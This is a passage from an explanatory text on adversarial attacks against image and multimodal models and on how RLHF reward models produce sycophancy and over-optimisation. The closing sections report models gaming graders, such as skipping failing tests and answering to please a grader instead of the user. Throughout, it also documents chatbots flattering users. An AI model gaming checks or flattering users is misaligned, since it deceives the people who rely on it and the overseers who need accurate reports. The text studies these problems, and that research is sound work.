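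They also said they had only meant to claim that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not all. If some do, removing flaws such as overfitting won't make the problem disappear. Nakkiran's results are compatible with this narrower claim, though the title "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs" suggests a broader one.

Later work supports the view that some adversarial changes alter real patterns in the data and others do not. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) attacked one network and measured how much each change affected four others that differed only in their random starting parameters. If a change alters a real pattern, the other networks' answers should shift too. Under weak attacks, a sizeable share of the successful changes hardly affected the other networks, but under stronger attacks, most successful changes affected them.

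They also applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. Afterwards, 95.1% of ordinary adversarial images kept the attacker's label. Only 3.9% of the images designed not to affect other networks kept that label, and 85.7% returned to their original class.

Crawford and colleagues also found a weakness in a companion experiment by Ilyas's team, which had tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10 by rebuilding each image to keep only what a robust network had computed from it. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images produced some robustness, but in Crawford's replication, accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255 was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for a network trained directly on attacked images. By Crawford's measure, the rebuilt images still contained non-robust features.

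### Too many features in too little space

Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that adversarial examples may come from how a network stores features, rather than from which features the data contain. Their proposed cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A layer with 20 units can hold 20 features in completely separate directions, or 100 if the directions overlap, which works well as long as only a few features are active at a time.

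The overlap gives an attacker a way in. If a small change raises feature i by δ_i, and that feature's direction overlaps with a target feature's direction by c_i, the target appears to rise by

$$\sum_i \delta_i c_i$$

If 200 features are each raised by 0.1 and each overlap by 0.05, each contributes only 0.005, but the total is 1.0. The network does well on ordinary images because they rarely activate so many overlapping features in the same direction. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear explanation, but applied to features inside the network instead of pixels.

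Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 made-up features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Changing the data to increase superposition generally made the networks easier to attack. Training the networks on attacked inputs reduced superposition.

The evidence from real networks is less direct, because nobody can measure or control their superposition exactly. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are designed to separate a layer's activity into individual features. These worked better on ImageNet networks trained to resist attacks, as one would expect if those networks' features overlapped less. PGD attacks raised the average number of active features in an ordinary network's last block of layers from 126 to 351. Gorton and Lewis conclude that superposition is probably a major factor in adversarial vulnerability, but they can't say how much of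 it superposition causes.

They also think the relabelling experiment worked because the attacks contain mixtures of features that are useful on ordinary images, and a network trained on the attacks can learn those features. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. The two accounts suggest different remedies. If the faint patterns are the problem, training has to discourage a network from using them, whereas if overlap is the problem, a network with enough capacity to represent its features separately should be harder to attack.

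Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to connect the accounts by proposing that training on attacked inputs makes a network drop its non-robust features, leaving fewer features to store and so less overlap. Elimadi used the same kind of small network and decided in advance which features were robust, making 30 strong by multiplying their values by 6 and 70 weak by multiplying theirs by 0.2. At all four settings tested, the network trained on attacked inputs dropped exactly the 70 weak features. At two of those settings, the ordinary network dropped none.

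The result fits the proposed chain of causes, but the experiment's design made that result likely. The weak features are 30 times smaller than the strong ones, so an attack of a given size can swamp them, and leaving them out adds very little to the network's error. The networks also reconstruct numbers rather than classify inputs. Elimadi says the next step is to look for the same effect in real models.

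### Training on attacked images

The most widely used defence is adversarial training, in which the model learns from images that an attack has altered. It replaces the ordinary training loss with the loss after the worst allowed change:

$$\min_{\theta}\; E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Adversarial training is a minimax problem. The inner part looks for the change to each image that raises the loss most, usually by projected gradient descent (PGD), and the outer part adjusts the parameters to lower that loss. The attack is repeated at every training step because the network has changed since the last one. Each altered image keeps its original label, so the network learns from information that ordinary labels don't provide, namely that a small change to the image should not alter the answer.

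Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the worst attack on logistic regression lowers the score for the correct class by exactly ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose one strong input contributes 1.0 to the correct answer and 100 faint inputs contribute 0.02 each, all with a weight of 1. The score is 1 + 2 = 3. An attacker with ε = 0.03 can subtract 0.03 × 101 = 3.03, which makes the answer wrong. If the training leads the model to ignore the faint inputs, its score drops to 1, but the attacker can subtract only 0.03.

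However, the model no longer uses the faint inputs, which are real evidence. If the strong input is misleading in some picture and contributes −0.5, the faint inputs would have raised the total to 1.5. Without them, the model misclassifies the picture, even though it is unaltered. This is one reason robust models tend to be less accurate on ordinary images.

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits altered by the gradient-sign method, and its error rate under that attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% to 90%, because random changes rarely line up with the weights. In 2017, Aleksander Mądry and colleagues replaced the single-step gradient-sign method with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several steps. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, training with a ten-step attack requires about nine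 times as much computation per training step.

### Defences that failed stronger tests

Many other defences did well in their original tests because the attacks were too weak. Like training, these attacks need a slope to follow. If a network's output hardly responds to small changes in the image, the slope can be so small that a computer rounds it to zero, and a gradient-sign attack then changes nothing. A larger or better-directed change may still alter the answer.

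Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the probabilities that a first network produces, failed in this way. The second network's slopes were almost always zero, so older attacks made no progress and stopped, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of work by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. Carlini and Wagner's stronger attacks succeeded. In another 2017 paper, they got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security", a 2018 paper by Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, described the general problem of hidden slopes.

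These failures led researchers to adopt a common test. AutoAttack, from 2020, combines four attacks, including improved versions of PGD, so a defence that blocks one may still fail against another. RobustBench, a public catalogue, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. These accuracies are still upper bounds on robustness, but they are harder to inflate by choosing a weak attack. Other methods prove, for some images, that no change within the limit can alter the model's answer.

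### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report accuracy with and without an attack, but not how accurate an ordinary model would have been. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds this comparison for 186 models in RobustBench. The table shows the most robust model in each of the four tests. The last column is the average drop in no-attack accuracy across the robust models that Bunzel could compare with a published result for an ordinary model of the same architecture.

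| Test and limit | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary model | Average cost, same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each value within 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, total distance within 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.5% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, each value within 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, each value within 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

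On CIFAR-10 without an attack, the most robust model makes 6.4 errors per 100 pictures, compared with 0.5 for the best ordinary model. With an attack at 8/255, the robust model makes about 25. CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, is much harder, and even the most robust model on it gets more than half of the attacked pictures wrong.

How much accuracy robust models lose depends a good deal on the comparison. The average robust model scores 12.0 points lower than the best ordinary model on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 29.5 points lower on CIFAR-100, but some of that gap comes from the ordinary models' better architectures or additional training data. The same-architecture comparison is fairer, though it covers only 90 of the 186 models. Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from published papers and software collections rather than retraining the models, so differences in training methods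 also affect the estimates. Wrong test labels lower the measured accuracy of both ordinary and robust models.

The averages include many older models, and newer ones tend to lose less. RobustBench's newest model dates from 2024, so its catalogue may be missing better results published since. The leading CIFAR-10 entry at 8/255 uses MeanSparse, a 2024 method that adjusts a network after training to make it more robust.

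### More data and larger models

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how much further adversarial training could go on CIFAR-10. They trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million artificial pictures of varying quality, and fitted a formula for the loss. With perfect artificial pictures, it is

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E stays. Using the formula to plan a larger run with 300 million pictures, they reached a robust accuracy of 74%, three points above the previous record.

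The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Matching people, whom the researchers also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. Their largest run used a little over 10²¹, so this estimate extends the curve by a factor of almost a billion and could easily be far off. It also assumes the same training methods and network design. It is safer to conclude that scaling up 2024's methods was a very inefficient way to improve robustness.

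The results differ for other kinds of alteration. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 existing models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks were visible changes to the images, made with patterned masks, added objects, blur and other damage, and changes of artistic style. The paper measured the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the change. This rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 for each tenfold increase in model size.

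On the fitted line for dataset size, the success rate falls only from about 36% for the smallest dataset to about 23% for the largest. The effects of model size and dataset size also overlap, because larger models usually had more training data. Data quality seems to matter too. The largest DINOv2 model, trained on a carefully selected collection, had the lowest success rate, at 10.3%, and models trained on about 155 times as much data did not quite match it.

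These figures can't be compared with robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, since the attacks don't search for each model's weakest point. Zimmerli and colleagues also trained networks on images with masks, and the training carried over to masks of new shapes but not new colours. Six people who classified masked pictures into ten categories were right more than 93% of the time at every level of difficulty.

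### Attacked images that mislead people

The estimate that people would reach only about 90% on CIFAR-10 comes from a small study by Bartoldson and colleagues. They showed people images that an attack had altered until the researchers' best network got them wrong. People also disagreed with the original label for some images, such as a picture labelled "horse" that no longer looked like one. The researchers estimate that about 10% of all attacked test images no longer fit their labels.

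The usual limit of 8/255 assumes that no change within it can alter what a picture shows, but this is sometimes false for pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels. When a change does alter what the picture shows, a robust network that gives the same answer as people is still marked wrong, so part of the measured gap between robust networks and perfect accuracy comes from a fault in the test. The 10% is a rough figure from a small group of people, but too large to ignore when the best networks are at about 75%.

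Earlier studies reviewed by Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that whether an attack also misleads people depends partly on the network it targets. In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues found that images designed to mislead ordinary networks also misled people, but only when they had little time to look. Guy Gaziv and colleagues reported in 2023 that attacks on robust networks misled people more easily. This fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues. If a robust network no longer uses the faint patterns, an attacker has to change something that people can see.

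### Models that combine images and text

Many current systems answer questions about images in words, usually by passing the output of a vision encoder to a language model. An attacker can alter the image as before. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of LLaVA, an openly available model of this kind, on describing images and answering questions about them. Under attack, the ordinary version averaged 1.0. A version whose vision encoder had some adversarial training averaged 20.1, and one with much more adversarial training, in both its encoder and its later instruction training, averaged 61.5.

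Longer reasoning alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. McDonald and colleagues cite tests in which OpenAI researchers gave o1-v, an early reasoning model that accepts images, adversarial images designed for other models. The attacks succeeded 46% of the time at first and still succeeded 39% of the time with the most reasoning.

McDonald and colleagues argue that reasoning helps only if the vision encoder gives the language model usable information. They tested InternVL 3.5, another open model, with and without adversarial training of its encoder, and found that longer reasoning was much more useful with the training. For an attacked picture of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the adversarially trained version's reasoning mentioned the snout 28 times. The ordinary version's reasoning mentioned it four times and stated that it was absent, and its answer was wrong.

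These results show that image attacks still worked on several multimodal models released up to 2025. They don't show how vulnerable the newest commercial models are, since developers may have added defences and outsiders can't calculate the slopes that the strongest attacks need. But attacks developed on open models can also work on closed ones, so keeping a model's parameters secret is not a complete defence. The same kind of search can exploit a model that scores text, such as a reward model trained on human ratings.

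## Human ratings of chatbot answers as training labels

A language model trained only to predict the next word of web pages has not learned to follow instructions. Developers turn it into a chatbot by training it further on two kinds of human label: example answers for it to imitate, and comparisons between answers it has generated. They fit a reward model to the comparisons, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

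### Example answers and comparisons

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, out of its language model GPT-3. About 40 contractors supplied the labels, and the training had three steps:

1. Contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to predict each next word of those answers. The label is the word the contractor wrote, and the loss is the usual cross-entropy.
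2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A ranking of four answers contains six comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. A reward model learned to predict the winner of each comparison.
3. The chatbot answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. Reinforcement learning adjusted it to raise the reward model's scores.

The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It worked well enough that contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth as many parameters as GPT-3.

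Imitation alone has limits, because people can often compare two answers that they could not have written themselves, and because matching a contractor's words is only a rough measure of answering well. After one pass through the example answers, the model's loss on held-out examples stopped improving, which normally means that further training will make the model worse. But more passes produced answers that people rated higher.

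A comparison records which answer a rater chose, so it is a proxy label for which answer is better. OpenAI's contractors usually had to guess what the person who wrote the prompt wanted. The company told them to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because that was what it really cared about.

### Turning comparisons into scores

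A reward model reads a prompt x and an answer y and produces a single number, r(x, y). The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}}$$

If w is the answer the rater chose and l is the one they rejected, the loss is

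$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,w) - r(x,l)\big)$$

Suppose the scores are 1.2 for A and 0.7 for B. The difference is 0.5, so the model predicts that a rater will choose A with probability 0.62. The table shows one training step with a learning rate of 0.5, treating the two scores as if training could adjust them directly:

| | Rater chooses A | Rater chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of that choice | 0.62 | 0.38 |
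| Loss | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| New score for A | 1.39 | 0.89 |
| New score for B | 0.51 | 1.01 |
| New probability that A wins | 0.71 | 0.47 |

In a real network, the step changes the parameters, which also moves the scores of other answers with similar features.

Training a model to score answers from raters' choices between pairs is ordinary supervised learning. If the score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, the method is exactly logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features, with a label of 1 when the rater chose the first answer. If raters tend to choose the longer of two equally good answers, the loss is lowest when longer answers score higher.

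Ouyang and colleagues' reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the contractors whose ratings they were trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other contractors. Pairs of contractors agreed 72.6% of the time, so some of the models' errors reflect disagreement between people.

### Training the chatbot on the scores

In the third step, the chatbot's parameters change to maximise its average score minus a penalty for moving away from the model it started as:

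$$\max_{\pi}\; E\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here π gives the probability of each possible answer, and π with the subscript "ref" is the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the first has moved from the second, and β sets the price of moving. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard solution:

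$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Under this formula, a slight preference among raters can become a much stronger one in the chatbot. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often, and raters prefer the first 56% of the time. A well-fitted reward model scores the first answer log(0.56/0.44) = 0.24 higher. If β is 1, the trained chatbot gives the first answer 56% of the time, matching the raters' preference. If β is 0.1, it gives that answer 92% of the time. Lamparth and colleagues used a β of 0.02 in their experiment, though the strength of the penalty also depends on the scale of the scores.

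Training itself also causes a distribution shift. The reward model learned from people's ratings of the starting model's answers, but the trained chatbot gives different ones. Training pushes the chatbot towards answers with high scores, including answers whose scores are too high.

### What raters reward besides quality

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) examined 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset that Anthropic had collected from crowd workers. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features alone predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

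Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer raters preferred, though it was not always the top one. Raters also tended to prefer truthful answers, and the two preferences conflict when the user is wrong. Other things being equal, no single feature changed the probability that raters preferred an answer by more than about six percentage points.

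Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and compared three replies to a user who believed each one: a plain correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user. The preference model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot, scored the agreeing reply above the plain correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the correction with an explanation highest, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time. The test was demanding because the researchers had used a related preference model to pick each agreeing reply from 4,096 candidates.

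Crowd workers usually chose a full explanation of why a misconception was wrong over a reply that agreed with it, but they did so less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so flattery can't explain their mistakes. They also weren't allowed to look anything up, and a well-written false answer is hard to reject without checking it.

Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. The same study found it in all five chatbots tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The accuracy of Meta's Llama 2 fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

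Human ratings are only part of the cause of sycophancy. Claude 2 showed some sycophancy before its reinforcement learning began. During that training, its feedback on users' work became more biased and it repeated users' errors more often. But using the preference model to choose the best of up to 32 answers from another model reduced the repetition of errors.

A newer study by researchers at Meta suggests that raters' taste for agreement is weak and depends on how a company collects the ratings. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model grade how agreeable each answer was in three sets of human comparisons:

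| Dataset | Who compared the answers | Winner more agreeable | Winner less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers playing the user | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

In the remaining pairs, the two answers were equally agreeable. Some of the gap is also justified, since a good answer agrees with a user who is right. But when users made invalid claims about morality or their relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The datasets differ in their raters, prompts and chatbots as well as their instructions, so we can't tell from this comparison what caused the difference.

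Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the results weaken the simple account that human ratings teach chatbots to flatter. This fairly describes the ratings, but even a weak preference for flattery can have a large effect after optimisation, as the arithmetic above shows.

Experiments with chatbots also suggest that people would give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes a study by Braden Hall and William Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. Those given a chatbot that validated their views enjoyed it more than those given one that challenged them, but felt they had learned less. The third chatbot, which had no special instructions, had about the same effect as the validating one.

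### Length, confidence and style in current reward models

In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five publicly downloadable reward models, four of them close to the best available. To measure length bias, they wrote three answers to each school maths question in a set: a concise correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length, and a correct answer more than twice as long. The oldest model chose the correct answer over the wrong one far more often when the correct answer was long. Several newer models chose the correct answer less often when it was long, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above it. Their developers had selected training data to remove the earlier preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

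All five models penalised answers that expressed doubt. When the researchers began a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, the models scored the confident one higher. Training a chatbot on such scores rewards it for sounding certain even when it is likely to be wrong.

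The models also responded to presentation, such as an answer's position in a list. Some gave higher or lower scores to text that resembled a particular language model's writing, though this effect was usually small.

For sycophancy, Fein and colleagues used only questions that a reward model got right on its own, then added a suggestion from the user:

| Reward model | Agrees when the user is wrong | Agrees when the user is right |
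|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

The first column should be zero. These results are for factual questions with known answers, and the models may do worse on personal advice, where opinions are harder to check. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reports a similar problem using 64 agreeing and 64 corrective replies to each prompt. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score for a significant share of prompts containing a misconception.

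### When the predicted score rises and the real one falls

Measuring how much harm optimisation does would require people to rate the chatbot's answers repeatedly during training, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores they defined as the truth. They used its labels on 100,000 comparisons to train smaller "proxy" reward models, then optimised a chatbot against a proxy and checked the chatbot's answers with the gold model.

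They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. It changes no parameters, but a larger n still means stronger optimisation, and the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

At first, both scores rose. Then the gold score peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

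$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model and the method, and this β is unrelated to the penalty in the training objective. Roughly, α describes how quickly the answers improve at first, and β how quickly the proxy becomes misleading. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.2, it changes like this:

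| Answers per prompt (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. This is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to all the data would have been.

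For the gold score to fall, the proxy must be systematically wrong about the answers that optimisation finds. Random error alone can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the two vary equally. Answers with proxy scores 2 above average then have true scores about 1 above average. The proxy overstates the difference, but answers with higher proxy scores are still better on average. Gao and colleagues give length as an example of systematic error. If longer answers are always better among those that people rated, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. In other experiments, they had seen optimised chatbots write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

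Larger proxies made the peak later and higher, and more comparisons also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing. A larger chatbot gained less from optimisation but was no more prone to over-optimisation, although the researchers compared only two sizes.

The gold model's labels were correct by definition, so the experiment measured the proxy's failure to predict the labels but not the labels' failure to reflect what people want. Real training has both problems. If raters preferred confident or flattering answers, a gold score that never fell would not protect against that bias.

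Later work has confirmed the general pattern that Gao and colleagues found. Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that their reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods well, with GPT-4's judgments used as the gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect, so developers can't use their formulas to work out how many ratings to buy.

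### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing it on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

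OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably added to the shift towards sycophancy.

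Changing the weights on different reward signals can make training favour flattery, even with no new errors in the labels. Suppose a frank answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.2 on users' clicks, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main reward has a weight of 0.8 and clicks 0.2, the frank answer wins by 0.84 to 0.66. With equal weights, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.60.

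OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It has not published experiments that remove one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the clicks contributed. But the account is plausible, and the company had little reason to invent a fault in its own training.

OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, but none of those required before a launch measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. The trial relied on clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it partly measured what the new reward had trained the model to increase. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it because the numbers were positive. It later called this the wrong decision.

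Afterwards, the company said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let behaviour problems block a launch even when other measurements look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to let volunteers try some models before launch, and to announce even small updates.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the problem, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction may also be biased towards flattery. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, summarises an experiment with 2,405 people in which a single conversation with a flattering chatbot made them surer they were right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted that chatbot more and were keener to use it again.

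The same statement announced more personalisation, to give users control over ChatGPT's behaviour. This could increase inappropriate agreement if it means giving the model more information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a user profile directly before a question raised the rate of such agreement by seven percentage points.

### Penalising length

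The simplest way to correct for a known bias is to subtract it from the score. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model using one of the Skywork reward models, with a penalty for each word fragment in the answer. The average length fell from 204 fragments to 170. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

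A likely reason is that expressions of doubt add length and reward models give them lower scores anyway, so leaving them out raises the score in two ways. This was one experiment on a small model, so it doesn't show that every length penalty backfires. But a developer who checked only the length would have missed the damage. Multiple-choice accuracy, a common check, would not have revealed it either, because it did not change.

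Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful repair from one that shifts the problem to another feature, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The outcome depends on which answers the chatbot gives after training, and those aren't in the test. They reviewed 30 published repairs and found too little information in each report to establish success. They advise optimising a chatbot against the repaired reward model, then measuring the length, confidence and sycophancy of its answers as well as their accuracy.

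Fein and colleagues tried a more selective repair, removing the direction in a reward model's internal numbers that separates long answers from short ones. When the repaired models chose the best of 64 answers to maths questions, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The method also reduced the penalty on answers that expressed doubt. It failed for sycophancy, because making a reward model agree less with users who were wrong also made it agree less with users who were right.

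### Better instructions and more reward models

Another approach is to improve the ratings themselves. Telling raters to put accuracy first should help when they can recognise the accurate answer. The small gap in Community Alignment is encouraging, though its instructions may not be the cause. Sharma and colleagues got some improvement without new ratings by showing Claude 2's preference model a conversation in which the user asked for truthful answers. But instructions aren't enough when crowd workers don't know that a claim is false. They also need time and sources to check it, or help from an expert.

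Developers can also train several reward models and combine their scores, such as by taking the average or the lowest. This reduces errors that differ between the models but does little against errors they share. If only one of five models overrates a strange answer, the combined score will be lower than that model's score. But all five of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalised answers that expressed doubt, so their average would too.

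### Limiting the optimisation

To avoid too much optimisation, developers can stop training earlier or raise the penalty for moving away from the starting model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like early stopping. It kept the chatbot closer to its starting point but did not give a better gold score at any given distance. They warn that other training settings might give a different result. Developers also lack the measure of true quality they would need to stop at the right moment.

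A limit controls how strongly the chatbot learns a bias that the reward model already has on ordinary answers, but it doesn't remove that bias. A tight limit also reduces real improvements.

Collecting new comparisons during training is a better response to the shift away from rated answers. Developers can have people rate the chatbot's latest answers, train a new reward model on the results and continue. If the training covers a total distance d in k such rounds, Gao and colleagues calculate that the final gold score rises by

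$$\beta\, d \log k$$

The calculation assumes that the coefficients stay the same from round to round, which the study did not test. New ratings from the same people will also reflect the same preferences, so they help correct the reward model's errors but not the raters' errors.

### AI raters and written principles

Companies increasingly have a language model compare the answers, guided by a set of written principles. This is cheaper than hiring people, and the principles can explicitly forbid flattery, but the model's ratings may not follow them. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes an experiment in which Google's Gemma model compared answers using the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. The researchers then fitted a reward model that adds up weighted scores for named behaviours. Sycophancy got a positive weight, although the constitution discourages it.

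Each weight in such a model belongs to a named behaviour, so the researchers could see the error and correct it. They required weights to be zero or more for good behaviours and zero or less for bad ones. Penalising sycophancy made the results less sensitive to the user's stated opinion. This correction applies only to behaviours that someone has listed.

The wording of the principles also matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with an AI rater whose instructions either emphasised or played down values such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. Emphasising them raised inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points. The researchers had picked 20 values likely to have this effect; among values chosen at random, some raised inappropriate agreement and others lowered it. So well-meant principles can encourage sycophancy, but they don't generally do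 so.

### Tasks that a program can check

For some tasks, developers can do without human ratings. A program can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run code against a set of tests. Flattery and confident prose don't affect its scores. But its checks may not cover everything developers want, and a model can game them, for example by marking failing tests to be skipped.

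A model can also learn to follow the grader instead of the user. *你的AI在干活还是在刷分* (钟, 2026) reports on an OpenAI study from July 2026 in which a model was asked for a random odd number and answered "4". Leftover data in its environment indicated that the grader rewarded even numbers.

OpenAI measured how much a model's behaviour depended on its beliefs about the grader. It trained two copies of the model on documents that made opposite claims about what the grader preferred, such as one style of code or another, then compared how the copies behaved. The difference between them grew as reinforcement learning went on. There was almost no difference when the documents described the preferences of users or developers instead. The versions tested had not yet had any safety training, so the result doesn't show how released models behave.

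Developers have made progress on reducing cheating. According to *Reward-Hacking* (2026), the security company Gray Swan published a tracker in December 2026 that compares how prone models are to reward hacking, and some cheat much less than others. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The OpenAI study gives a reason for caution about any such test, since a model that has learned to work out what a grader wants may behave honestly because it infers that the grader is checking for honesty.

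A program cannot check the answers to many of the questions people ask chatbots, such as whether to apologise to a friend. Developers therefore still depend on ratings from people, or from models that imitate them, for this kind of advice, where sycophancy does the most harm.
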